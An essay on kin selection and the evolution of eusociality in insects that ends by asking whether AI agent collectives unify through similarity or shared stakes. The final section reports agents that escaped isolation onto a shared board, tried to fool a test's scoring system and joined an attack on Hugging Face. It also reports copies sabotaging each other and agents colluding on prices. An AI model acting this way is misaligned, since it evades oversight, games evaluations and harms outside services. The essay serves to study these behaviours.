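A small example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a female's relatedness to her siblings is either 0.5, as in a family with one father, or 0.3, as in a family with five equally successful fathers. By helping, she adds either 0.8 or 1.2 siblings for each offspring she gives up. Her relatedness to her own offspring is 0.5, so selection on her favours helping only if the number of siblings added, multiplied by her relatedness to them, is more than 0.5.

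| Relatedness to siblings | Siblings added for each offspring given up | Value of the added siblings | Does selection favour helping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | No |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 | No |

Imagine a biologist who studies only species with a relatedness of 0.5 and finds that the productivity of helping fully explains which ones evolve helpers. A second biologist studies only species where helpers would add 1.2 siblings, and finds that relatedness fully explains which ones evolve them. Both are right about the species they studied, but each would be wrong to conclude that the other factor is not a cause. A third biologist, who studies only species where helpers would add 0.8 siblings, finds no helpers in any of them and might suspect that relatedness is irrelevant.

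There is also no general way to say how much of the result is due to relatedness and how much to productivity, because the two multiply each other in Hamilton's rule. A species with a relatedness of 0.3 and a productivity of 0.8 would evolve helpers only if both rose to the higher value.

High relatedness is not necessary in this example. At a relatedness of 0.3, a helper who added 2 siblings for each offspring she gave up would gain 0.60, the same as in the one case where helping succeeds. Any number of added siblings above about 1.67 per offspring would be enough. But some relatedness and a sufficiently productive way of helping are both necessary, at least when the helper's genes determine whether she helps.

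### What actually varied

Once we separate the two meanings, the remaining question is historical. To find out which factor explains why only some species became eusocial, biologists need to know which factor varied among the species that could have.

Field studies show that ecology can affect whether helping satisfies Hamilton's rule, even within a single species. Bourke reviewed ten studies of animals that gave up some of their own reproduction to help others, and in three of them helping satisfied the rule only in some circumstances. In the carpenter bee *Xylocopa sulcatipes*, some females guard a shared nest instead of nesting alone. Guarding satisfied the rule in 1986 but not in 1987, apparently because few females had their nests taken over that year, so nesting alone was more successful. In the paper wasp *Polistes annularis*, joining another female's nest did not satisfy the rule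 in 1977, when a drought seems to have reduced the output of shared nests. In 1978 it did so in groups of two or three females, but not in larger ones.

Bourke attributes these changes to *b* and *c*, which fits the view that ecology often determines whether relatives help. But all these females could still breed, so the studies do not show what produced a fixed worker caste.

Whether relatedness was a cause of eusociality in bees and wasps depends on how their ancestors mated. If Boomsma is right that multiple mating was rare among those ancestors, relatedness within families hardly varied, and the claim that ecology determined which families evolved workers would be largely correct. Coyne agrees that either factor can make the difference, but thinks the 2008 study suggests that relatedness did. That study cannot establish which factor did without data on solitary species.

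Relatedness varied much more between families and other kinds of group. Nowak and Allen's set of equally related species leaves out this kind of comparison. In sponge-dwelling shrimp, workers evolved only in families and never in communal groups, and relatedness may well have made the difference.

How much each factor can vary also matters. Multiple mating can at worst double the number of siblings a helper has to add, whereas the chance that a daughter who leaves will breed could easily vary by more than a factor of two. For a similar reason, Nonacs suspects that success after leaving and the amount a helper can add at home may matter more than variation in relatedness within groups. But this twofold limit applies only within families, and the number of young a helper must add grows without limit as relatedness approaches zero.

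## Can eusociality begin when relatedness is low?

Hamilton's rule allows eusociality to begin at low relatedness if helpers are productive enough. The dispute over the monogamy hypothesis therefore depends partly on how productive early helpers could be, which biologists have rarely measured.

### How much early helpers add in a paper wasp

In *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality*, Di Pietro, Caliari Oliveira and Wenseleers measured the value of helpers in the paper wasp *Polistes gallicus*. They collected 20 nests near Barcelona, each with a single founding queen, around the time the first workers emerged. Until each colony began to raise males and future queens, they removed about half of the new workers from one group of nests, about a quarter from a second group and none from a third. The removals imitated a population in which only some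 daughters stay to help. Twelve colonies, four from each group, survived long enough to raise males and future queens.

The number of males and future queens rose linearly with the total number of workers, so workers in large colonies were as productive as those in small ones. But their number rose more and more steeply with the share of daughters that stayed. Workers that emerge early help raise more workers, who then help too, so the workforce grows faster as it gets larger.

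In the model that Di Pietro and colleagues fitted to these results, the number of workers *W* changes each day by

*bp*(*W* + 1) − *μW*

where *p* is the share of daughters that stay, *b* is the number of young each adult adds per day (0.094), *μ* is the workers' death rate (0.052), and the 1 stands for the queen. All the early young are female, and the colony switches to raising males and future queens about 69 days into a 97-day season. With these values, the equation gives:

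| Share of daughters that stay | Workers alive at the switch | Males and future queens raised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38 | 55 |
| 75% | 10 | 16 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 |

The increasing returns come from raising the share of daughters that stay, not the number of workers, so they give no reason to think that one worker achieves less than half as much as two.

### Why single mating matters at this productivity

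The model then follows a rare dominant allele that makes daughters stay during the early part of the season. Colonies with more carriers have more helpers and raise more breeders. But within a colony, carriers leave fewer descendants than their non-carrier sisters, because helpers do not breed. The allele spreads only if the gain in colony output outweighs this loss.

Multiple mating could help a rare allele by making it more likely that at least one of a mother's mates carries it. Olejarz and colleagues had made a similar point about alleles for worker sterility. But if a mother mates with one carrier and one non-carrier, only half of her daughters inherit the allele from their father.

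The model assumes that, in the solitary ancestor, half of the early young are male and the switch comes halfway through the season. A colony then has about 2 workers at the switch if all its daughters carry the allele and stay, but about 0.6 if half of them do. Double mating therefore doubles the number of colonies with a carrier father but reduces the number of workers in each by about 70%.

This helps explain why, at the productivity measured in *P. gallicus*, eusociality can evolve only when mothers mate once, and why it would require more productive colonies if they mated multiple times.

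Helping must also last long enough early in the season to build up a workforce, but the switch must come before about 70% of the season has passed, presumably because carriers produced too late have little time to help the allele spread. In *P. gallicus* the switch comes at 71%, just past this limit. However, the limit assumes the ancestral sex ratio, whereas *P. gallicus* today raises only females early in the season, which gives it more workers.

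Helpers in the model are no better at raising young than solitary females, so their advantage comes entirely from when they work. The allele also spreads more easily if it keeps most of its carriers at home. Some bee and wasp populations have an effective size of only about 100, so selection on an allele has to exceed about 1% to overcome chance. Models that assume very weak selection can leave out this requirement.

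The study brings measured productivity into an argument that had relied heavily on assumed values. However, its data come from 12 colonies of *Polistes*, a wasp genus that has been eusocial for about 50 million years, so they provide limited evidence about a solitary ancestor. The model also requires the queen's egg-laying to increase with the size of her workforce, so a queen with two workers must lay three times as many eggs as she would alone. Field asks why a female from a solitary species would already be able to do that. If she could not, early helpers would have added less, and high relatedness would have mattered more.

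However, the model leaves out the founding queen's death, so it omits the benefit of helpers saving an orphaned brood. Including this benefit could have lowered the relatedness helpers needed.

### Mothers who underfeed their daughters

A mother can also make helping worthwhile at low relatedness by reducing what her daughter gives up by staying. In *Maternal manipulation of offspring size can trigger the evolution of eusociality*, Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider (2024) simulated this in a haplodiploid insect with two broods a year. Daughters from the spring brood can leave to breed in summer or stay to help raise the summer brood. The amount of food a mother gives each spring daughter evolves and determines the daughter's body size. Daughters' tendency to leave or stay also evolves and depends on their size. Each simulation starts with 1,000 solitary nests and runs for a million years.

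When small females gathered food equally well whether they bred or helped, eusociality evolved at averages of up to about 1.3 mates per female. That average could mean that 30% of females mate twice and the rest once. Control over body size made no difference.

Eusociality did not need strict single mating because some spring males survive to mate with summer females, which reduces the reproductive prospects of summer males. Spring daughters therefore gain more from raising sisters, to whom they can be related by 3/4, than from raising brothers. This modestly revives the haplodiploidy hypothesis for a particular life cycle.

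Rees-Baylis and colleagues then assumed that small females gather more food as helpers than as breeders, perhaps because helpers do not have to develop ovaries. The table applies their formula to three body sizes on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Spring daughter | Body size | Food gathered as a breeder | Food gathered as a helper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal size at the start | 5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 1.00 |
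| Average helper when mothers mate once | 4.15 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 1.06 |
| Average helper when mothers mate twice | 2.83 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.56 |

If we ignore the extra value of sisters, a daughter does better by helping when the ratio is above 1 if her mother has mated once, or above 1.33 if her mother has mated twice. The medium-sized daughter should therefore help only if her mother has mated once, but the smallest should help in either case. The smallest daughter would have done better as a well-fed breeder, but once she is small, helping is her best option.

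With this assumption and maternal control, eusociality evolved when mothers averaged up to 1.4 mates. At averages of 1.5 or more, some simulations produced nests in which small daughters helped and larger ones left. When every mother mated twice, this happened in 6 of 20 simulations, and the other 14 populations stayed solitary. A stronger handicap for small breeders allowed full eusociality at higher mating frequencies.

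The result depends on small females being worse at breeding than at helping, which Field calls a critical untested assumption. A daughter who could raise 2.5 young alone or add 5 to her mother's brood should help if her mother has mated once. But if she is also a poor forager and could raise 5 alone but add only 2, she should leave. Small females may make relatively better helpers where the main job is guarding the nest against small enemies such as ants, because body size may then matter less.

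Some evidence comes from the sweat bee *Halictus scabiosae*. Brand and Chapuisat (2012), in *Born to be bee, fed to be worker?*, report that mothers stock each cell with all the food a larva will get and could therefore restrict a daughter's growth. Daughters from the first brood usually help, though they can also breed. However, Couchoux and Field (2019), in *Parental manipulation of offspring size in social groups*, note that a queen may also make workers small to produce more of them, so small workers are not proof of manipulation.

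Rees-Baylis and colleagues also cite two bees with small helpers and some multiple mating, *Halictus rubicundus* and *Ceratina calcarata*. About 20% of nests in the first species and 9.4% in the second have a mother who mated more than once. If these mothers mated twice, the species average about 1.2 and 1.1 mates per mother, which is low enough for eusociality to evolve in the model without manipulation. These bees make the model's life cycle more plausible, but they are not examples of eusociality in highly promiscuous species.

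### Objections to the model of underfed daughters

Da Silva (2024), in *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control*, objected, as Field had, that manipulation could not evolve until small daughters already tended to stay and help. Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider (2024), in *Reply to da Silva*, maintained that helping can emerge without first evolving as an adaptation. Their simulations start with some helping because 3% of daughters stay at the nest from the beginning. The objection therefore applies to species in which daughters never stay, but not to those in which a few stay by accident.

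In his January 2025 letter, Boomsma accused Rees-Baylis and colleagues of modeling situations that have never occurred in nature. He criticized them for fixing the mating frequency, since they had admitted that single mating would plausibly evolve if the frequency could change. He also pointed out that the model resembles sweat bees, which have never evolved castes that diverge before adulthood. He accepts that mothers may manipulate helpers who can still breed, but denies that coercion can establish a permanent worker caste.

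Fixing the mating frequency is a reasonable way to test whether eusociality requires single mating in principle, just as Liao and colleagues mixed daughters between nests to test the effect of relatedness. It cannot show that promiscuous ancestors existed. But if mothers evolved single mating only after their daughters had begun to help, single mating would be partly a consequence of eusociality. Later descendants would all trace back to a singly mated ancestor, so the 2008 reconstruction could not reveal the earlier promiscuity.

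Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider answered in *Reply to Boomsma* (2025) that the evidence for monogamous ancestors is inconclusive. That is reasonable for the insects in which helping began, but the evidence that living species had monogamous ancestors is fairly strong.

Boomsma's point about permanent castes is harder to answer. Rees-Baylis and colleagues say that some of their scenarios meet his stricter definition of eusociality because mothers make small daughters sterile. In the main version, however, a daughter of the average helper's size could still gather 4.5 units of food as a breeder, and only females smaller than 1.5 would fail completely. The simulations are therefore better evidence that helping can evolve under multiple mating than that a sterile caste can.

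Coercion might still be a step towards such a caste. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* proposes that mothers can at first force their daughters to help, and that the helping can later become voluntary. Suppose a singly mated mother makes her daughter stay and help, which adds four siblings, when the daughter could have left and raised five young of her own. If mothers later evolve to lay more eggs, so that the same work adds six siblings, a daughter does better by staying and no longer needs to be coerced.

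### What unrelated females gain by nesting together

Some bees regularly nest in groups of unrelated females, the extreme case of low relatedness. One is *Euglossa cybelia*, an orchid bee from Costa Rica. Henske, Fernández Otárola and colleagues (2025), in *Nest founding by mixed kin groups in communally nesting orchid bees*, watched up to seven females building a nest together. The females spent five days making a resin envelope under a leaf before any of them built a brood cell. Genetic tests later showed that the nest's 16 adult females belonged to six groups of sisters, with an average relatedness of about zero between groups. The nest's eggs came from nine mothers. In three nests from another year, no two adults were full sisters.

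The bees seem to benefit by sharing the work of building the envelope, but this may not be the whole explanation, because a single female of a related species can finish one in an estimated six days. *E. cybelia* females also seem to have no hierarchy, and each raises her own young. In several other *Euglossa* species, mothers share a nest with younger females and dominate reproduction. Orchid bee females mate only once, which makes each mother's daughters full sisters, yet no fixed caste has evolved in this group.

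*Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees* compares groups of relatives with groups of non-relatives. Dominant females shared less reproduction with related subordinates than with unrelated ones, and related females had higher total fitness. This suggests that unrelated subordinates need a larger share of the offspring to make staying worthwhile.

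Groups built an average of 8.4 new cells before researchers removed the subordinates, and the dominant females built an average of 4.8 alone afterward. Each group had at least two females but built, on average, less than twice as many cells as a lone dominant, so groups produced fewer cells per female. They may still have protected their young better.

Unrelated females can also work for others without breeding much themselves. Leadbeater, Carruthers and colleagues (2010), in *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp*, report that nearly a third of the females who join *Polistes dominulus* nests are unrelated to the dominant female. They help raise her young but may later inherit the nest. These unrelated helpers foraged and defended the nest as much as related ones did, and were no more aggressive. The wasps may be unable to tell kin from non-kin, or the chance of inheriting the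 nest may be enough for related and unrelated females alike to help.

Wilson's carpenter bees may also be waiting to breed, but *Systematics and biology of Xylocopa subgenus Schonnherria (Hymenoptera, Apidae) in Argentina* notes that the social behaviour of large carpenter bees is still poorly studied.

Ant queens sometimes start nests together too, and queens that normally start alone can divide the work when researchers force them to share a nest. Field warns that this ability may come from their social ancestry. Like unicolonial ants, these ants inherited their worker caste from ancestors that lived in families.

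### Has a sterile caste ever started among non-relatives?

Neither these studies nor the comparisons of shrimp and communal bees in earlier sections describe a lifelong sterile caste that began in a group of non-relatives. Hamilton's rule predicts this absence if helpers control their own behaviour, because an unrelated female gains from the group only if she can still breed.

Low relatedness within families is a less extreme case, and sterile workers are common in such families. But queens in these lineages probably began mating with many males only after workers had lost the ability to mate, as Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues found in their 2008 comparative study, *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*.

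Boomsma, Huszár and Pedersen (2014), in *The evolution of multiqueen breeding in eusocial lineages*, argue that if fixed castes always began under strict monogamy, lineages with several breeding females per nest had to give up shared breeding before they could evolve such castes. Their descendants could return to it later, as many ants did.

*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) helps to explain why low relatedness is less of a problem once castes are fixed. It models colonies in which only the queen reproduces. Workers cannot compete with her to have offspring, so all selection acts between colonies. If the workers' genes affect how the colony behaves, their relatedness to the queen must be above zero to guarantee that selection can act on those genes, but it does not have to be high. The model explains how selection can improve an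 existing colony, but not how its workers became sterile.

### Do ecology and relatedness predict different stages?

The two sides could be reconciled if ecology predicts which animals live in groups and help flexibly, while high relatedness predicts which of them evolve fixed castes. Unrelated orchid bees and paper wasps fit the first part of this proposal because they cooperate where sharing a nest benefits them. No sterile castes are known among non-relatives, which fits the second part.

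But relatedness also seems to affect flexible helping. In five of the eight lineages in the 2008 study, all workers can mate, yet the ancestors of these lineages were probably singly mated too. Helping is also associated with monogamy in birds and mammals. Ecology therefore predicts whether animals share a home better than it predicts whether they raise one another's young.

High relatedness is also a poor predictor of fixed castes, because many singly mated bees and wasps never evolved them. Ecology may also matter, through its effect on colony size. Field points out that as a group grows, each worker has less chance of replacing the queen, so she loses less by giving up the ability to breed. More specialised workers can then make the colony larger still. High relatedness may have been necessary for this process to begin, and ecology may have determined which families grew large enough for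 fixed castes to evolve.

The evidence that monogamy was necessary rests on few cases. In *Beyond promiscuity* (2013), Boomsma lists ants, some bees, some wasps and some termites as the insects that evolved distinct castes from strictly monogamous ancestors. If we count each group as one origin and repeat the earlier calculation for the 2008 study, the probability that all four would be monogamous by chance is 6% if half of the possible lineages were monogamous, and 66% if nine-tenths were.

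If even one fixed caste began while mothers were mating with several males, or while several queens were breeding in the same nest, then strict monogamy is not always necessary. Termites could be such a case if their ancestral colonies often merged before soldiers evolved. A caste that began among non-relatives would be a more serious problem, because Hamilton's rule could explain it only if individuals other than the workers controlled the workers' sterility.

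The claim about flexible helping is easier to test, because many living species still help flexibly. If relatedness consistently explained why some species have helpers and others with similar nests, food and dangers do not, ecology alone would not predict flexible helping. The comparison of sponge-dwelling shrimp already suggests that relatedness explains some of this difference.

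## Which factor should predict the unification of AI collectives

The two explanations of eusociality suggest different predictions about artificial intelligence. Companies can run thousands of AI agents at once, each using an AI model to carry out a task over many steps. These agents could come to act as one unit, giving up their own goals for the group's. If resemblance drives this unification, it should happen mainly among copies of one model. If the benefits of cooperation drive it, it should depend on what the agents share and how much each can achieve alone.

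### Copies that accept deletion

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) made a prediction of the first kind before today's AI agents existed. He considered emulations, which are software versions of human brains. They could do almost any human job, and their owners could copy them cheaply. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

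Suppose an emulation works best in the first hour after it wakes. Its owner could save its state when it wakes, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. The owner could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would let another member replace it.

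Competition would then favour superorganisms. Owners would keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely covered the cost of its hardware. At that point, even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage outbid the others, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run.

The argument resembles Hamilton's rule, although Shulman does not use it. Copying makes *r* high, and the extra output contributes to *b* by paying for more copies. But the similarity between copies is only part of his case. He expects the pressure towards superorganisms to grow with the benefits of cooperation, and he thinks many different beliefs could lead an emulation to accept deletion. For example, it might regard a recent copy as itself, or it might give up its life for a cause, as a soldier does.

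Shulman also points out that an emulation that cares equally about two of its copies would want them to care equally about each other, and could train them to do so. As with maternal control in insects, the ancestor's interests shape how its descendants treat one another.

### Hanson's objections

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that coordination requires so much sharing of values. Individuals with identical values can still coordinate badly. In nature and in human organisations, loyalty is often strong within small groups, such as teams and firms, but much weaker across a nation or a species.

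Keeping values shared also has drawbacks. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. Regularly replacing them with a standard copy loses what they have learned, but if they are left to adapt, their values may drift apart, and detecting and correcting that drift could take a lot of resources.

Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that each copy will stop running when it can no longer cover its costs. Emulations would need property rights anyway to prevent theft between lineages, so extending them to copies of the same emulation would cost little. He concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate "a bit better", but sees no reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

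Contracts only work if someone can enforce them against a copy that changes its mind. Worker policing in honeybees shows that coercion can keep order where relatedness is low, so Hanson's alternative is plausible where enforcement takes few resources. Shulman's superorganisms would have the greatest advantage where no court can enforce contracts, for example in war.

Both writers also assume that the minds involved, like people, usually want to go on living. An AI agent built on a language model might let its developers stop it even if it shared no values with its replacement. Deletion would then be no obstacle, and willingness to be deleted would be little evidence that agents had become one unit.

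### The ecological prediction

The evidence from insects suggests another prediction, though it is an inference from biology, not a finding about AI. Agents should unite when they share something worth defending, such as a memory, a set of tools or access to a computer system, which would be the counterpart of fortress defense. They should also unite when others can finish work that one agent cannot, as in life insurance. For example, an agent may use up its allotted computation before it finishes a task, and its work is wasted unless another agent can continue it.

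| In insects | Possible counterpart among AI agents | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Running on the same model | Copies can have different instructions, information and rewards |
| Offspring that a helper gives up | Progress on the agent's own task | Finishing a task does not produce more copies |
| Defensible nest | Shared memory, tools or access | An agent may be able to copy what it needs and leave |
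| Survivors who raise a dead helper's brood | Agents that continue unfinished work | A developer can save the work and restart the agent |

A shared memory should therefore hold agents together best if others keep adding to it, because any copy an agent left with would soon be out of date. Access that agents would lose by leaving should have a similar effect. Agents should have less reason to unite if their developer saves their work and lets them resume it.

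### Why identical models may not be relatives

Hamilton's relatedness coefficient, *r*, measures how similar interacting individuals are compared with the rest of the population. Copies of one model have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, but this alone is not enough to treat them as clones with an *r* of 1.

Suppose 90% of agents run on one model and 10% on another, and they meet at random. Two agents that meet share a model 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). That is also the average for the whole population, so *r* is (0.82 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or zero. If agents met only copies of their own model, *r* would be 1. If every agent ran on the same model, the formula would give 0/0, because there would be no differences between models for selection to act on.

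In Shulman's market, copies work together and compete with other lineages, so *r* is high. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model for its own purposes may have no competing lineage among them. Those agents might still cooperate, but not because helping a copy spreads one set of weights at the expense of another.

Relatedness matters in biology because it tracks inherited differences that affect reproduction. AI agents do not reproduce by completing tasks. Developers decide which models to train further and which to copy, much as Darwin's cattle breeder bred from the relatives of a slaughtered animal. If a developer rewards agents for group results, the next version of the model may cooperate more, even though every agent in the test has stopped running. Rewarding only individual results may make the next version compete more, although the copies are equally similar in both cases.

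Agents can also pass on habits without passing on weights. If one agent leaves a rule in a shared record and others adopt it, the rule can spread between different models. For such a rule, having read the same record might matter more than running on the same model.

### Copies that fight and competitors that collude

Experiments by the AI company Anthropic suggest that identical weights are not enough to unify a collective. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon treated one another as deliberate obstacles and began to sabotage one another's work.

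Instructions started the conflicts, but the model affected whether the copies could resolve them. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With its Mythos 5 model, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Clones have no genetic reason to fight, so this result counts against the view that weights work like genes. Shared goals may be a closer counterpart to relatedness than shared weights. But defining relatedness that way makes the prediction nearly trivial, since it then amounts to the claim that agents with the same goals will pursue them together. It is also hard to separate from the ecological prediction, because a developer can create both a common goal and a common stake with one instruction.

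Agents that behave alike do not necessarily cooperate, either. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their total reward. In another experiment, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. In one run, the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests they submitted.

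Even a common goal did not ensure good coordination. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game together. As the groups grew, the share of proposed changes that reached the finished program fell, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high rate of completed changes. This fits Hanson's point that shared values do not guarantee coordination, especially on a large scale.

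Agents with separate goals, however, cooperated when it was profitable. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not send messages, they still matched one another's prices by reading a public list.

These experiments favour the ecological prediction for temporary cooperation, but they are not a clean test because Anthropic reports no comparison with groups of mixed models. Copies may collude more easily because each can anticipate what the others will do. The colluding agents also kept their own goals, so they were more like unrelated ant queens sharing a nest than like sterile workers.

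How much agents gain by working together also varies. Anthropic had 45 agents search software for security flaws while sharing a forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned section alone. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group also processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the parts of the software that both covered, they found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computation. If the benefit of cooperation, *b*, can be this close to zero, a shared forum alone is a weak reason to expect unification.

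### The message board of July 2026

A much larger group of agents formed by accident in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills, and each was supposed to work in isolation. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found ways to use a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

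The agents ran on more than one model. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, though METR could not rule out a few others. OpenAI also says the internal model was the main driver of the incident.

GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less likely to join the attack. A search for agents that had used the main board found 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol, so about 10% of the users were Sol. If Sol made up 5% of the 700 attackers, about 35 of its 122 agents joined (29%), compared with about 665 of the internal model's 1,074 (62%).

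That could suggest agents join more readily when most of the group shares their model, but the evidence is weak. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes the 5% as a share of activity rather than of agents in a summary of the full report. OpenAI also calls the internal model "highly persistent", so it may simply have been more likely to keep looking for ways to succeed.

The agents had much to gain from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they faced the same scoring system, so one way of fooling it could have helped them all. The board also preserved work that would otherwise have been lost. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. This resembles life insurance, although the first agent was still running when it handed over its work.

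METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even given a long time. But the agents did not find a general way to fool the scoring system during the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped rather than distracted them. The expected benefit of coordinating may therefore have mattered more than the actual benefit.

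### Sacrifice when there was little to lose

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. This looks like the behaviour of Shulman's superorganisms, but they often had little to lose. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for others with little budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves. One volunteer still had a large budget but agreed to end its run after others urged it to. Its recorded reasoning included "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

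An agent could decide differently when it expected to lose more. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to try it, but cancelled shortly before finishing because it judged the danger to its own task too great.

In Hamilton's terms, *c* was close to zero for many of the volunteers, as it is for a honeybee worker that cannot mate. Their sacrifices are therefore weak evidence of how strongly the agents valued one another's success. A sacrifice by an agent with a good chance of completing its own task would be a better test.

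### Shared identity or an exchange of help?

The agents in the incident may have come to see themselves as parts of a collective. They used that word in their reasoning, and one wrote, "We should obey collective." They may also have helped others because they expected help in return. Both can be true of the same group, since an agent may join for its own benefit and later adopt the group's aims.

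METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An AI model labelled their motives, and each agent could have several. The investigators did not check the labels carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
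| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

Most of the agents seem to have joined to get something that would help with both their own tasks and others' tasks. The last category combines the two readings, so it cannot distinguish between them.

Other evidence is mixed. METR found only a few explicit trades, which counts against direct bargaining but not against a general expectation that agents who contributed to the board would benefit from it in return. METR did not notice any agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Agents also shared discoveries that had no clear value for their own tasks, which fits a shared identity better than an exchange.

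In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) proposes a third reading, in which rules the agents had created together began to constrain them. The agent that wrote about obeying the collective had promised to run a risky experiment but then tried to delay it. Another agent reminded it of its commitment, and the first agent decided in its reasoning to go ahead. Grinbaum warns against treating such cases as altruism, and he does not assume that agents' stated reasons are the real causes of their behaviour.

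The agents' rules also bear on the dispute between Shulman and Hanson. Most of the agents ran on one model, yet they developed conventions for who owned a resource, when others should wait and who could veto a plan. Some later signed their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. These conventions resemble the property rights that Hanson expected copies to need, although the agents sometimes ignored them.

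Training, rather than a shared identity or an exchange, could explain some of the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. METR's investigation did not cover whether this caused their behaviour on the board.

We cannot tell from the incident whether similarity or shared benefits mattered more, because both were high. Most agents ran on one model, and they faced the same test and scoring system. Among agents on that model, finding the board may explain why some joined and others worked alone, just as ecology may explain the differences among equally related wasps. Similarity could still have been necessary. To find out, we would need to know what a group of very different models would have done with the same board and impossible tasks.

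### Separating similarity from shared stakes

A controlled experiment could compare four kinds of groups by varying whether the agents run on the same model and whether they have shared stakes.

Suppose each group has five agents, and an agent can give up 1 point of its own score to produce 6 points. With shared stakes, all five agents split the 6 points equally, so the helper gets back 1.2. With separate stakes, the other four agents get all 6 points. The table shows the helper's net gain or loss if it valued its copies' scores as much as its own and other models' scores not at all.

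| Group | Shared stakes | Separate stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | +5 | +5 |
| Five different models | +0.2 | −1 |

If similarity works like relatedness, copies should help whether stakes are shared or separate, and different models should help only when stakes are shared. If only an agent's own return matters, both groups should help when stakes are shared and refuse when they are separate. The most informative comparison is therefore between copies and different models when stakes are separate.

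Researchers could also reduce the gain from 6 points to 3. With shared stakes, the helper's own share would then be less than what it gives up by helping. As in the earlier example of a group of five, helping would be worthwhile only if the agent valued a point for any other member at more than a sixth of a point for itself. This would show whether a little similarity can make up for a return that is slightly too small.

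Models differ in how readily they cooperate, so each would also need testing in groups of its own copies. Suppose 90% of agents help in groups of model A and 50% in groups of model B. If similarity has no effect, about 70% should help in groups that are half A and half B. Only a lower figure would suggest that similarity matters. The models should have similar abilities, and every group should have the same tools and means of communication.

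The result would also depend on whether the agents knew which others were copies. Ants accept nestmates by smell without measuring kinship, and agents on a message board may likewise help anyone who uses it. Researchers could hide the models' identities from some groups and reveal them to others, to separate the effect of resemblance from that of knowing about it.

In a test that distinguishes unification from ordinary teamwork, helping must require an agent to give up something it could otherwise have achieved. Each agent should therefore have a task it can complete alone, which many agents in the July incident lacked. After the group has worked together for a time, researchers could separate the agents' stakes so that one agent's success no longer benefits the others. Agents that cooperated only for their own return should then stop helping, while members of a unified group should continue.

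Such an experiment would show how existing models behave, but it would not test Shulman's claim that selection favours superorganisms. Testing that claim would take many rounds, with the results of each determining which models get copied. Researchers could keep copies together in some populations and mix them with other models in the rest, much as Liao, Rong and Queller mixed daughters between nests. If models that sacrifice their own scores spread only where copies stay together, relatedness would matter for AI in the same sense as in Hamilton's rule.
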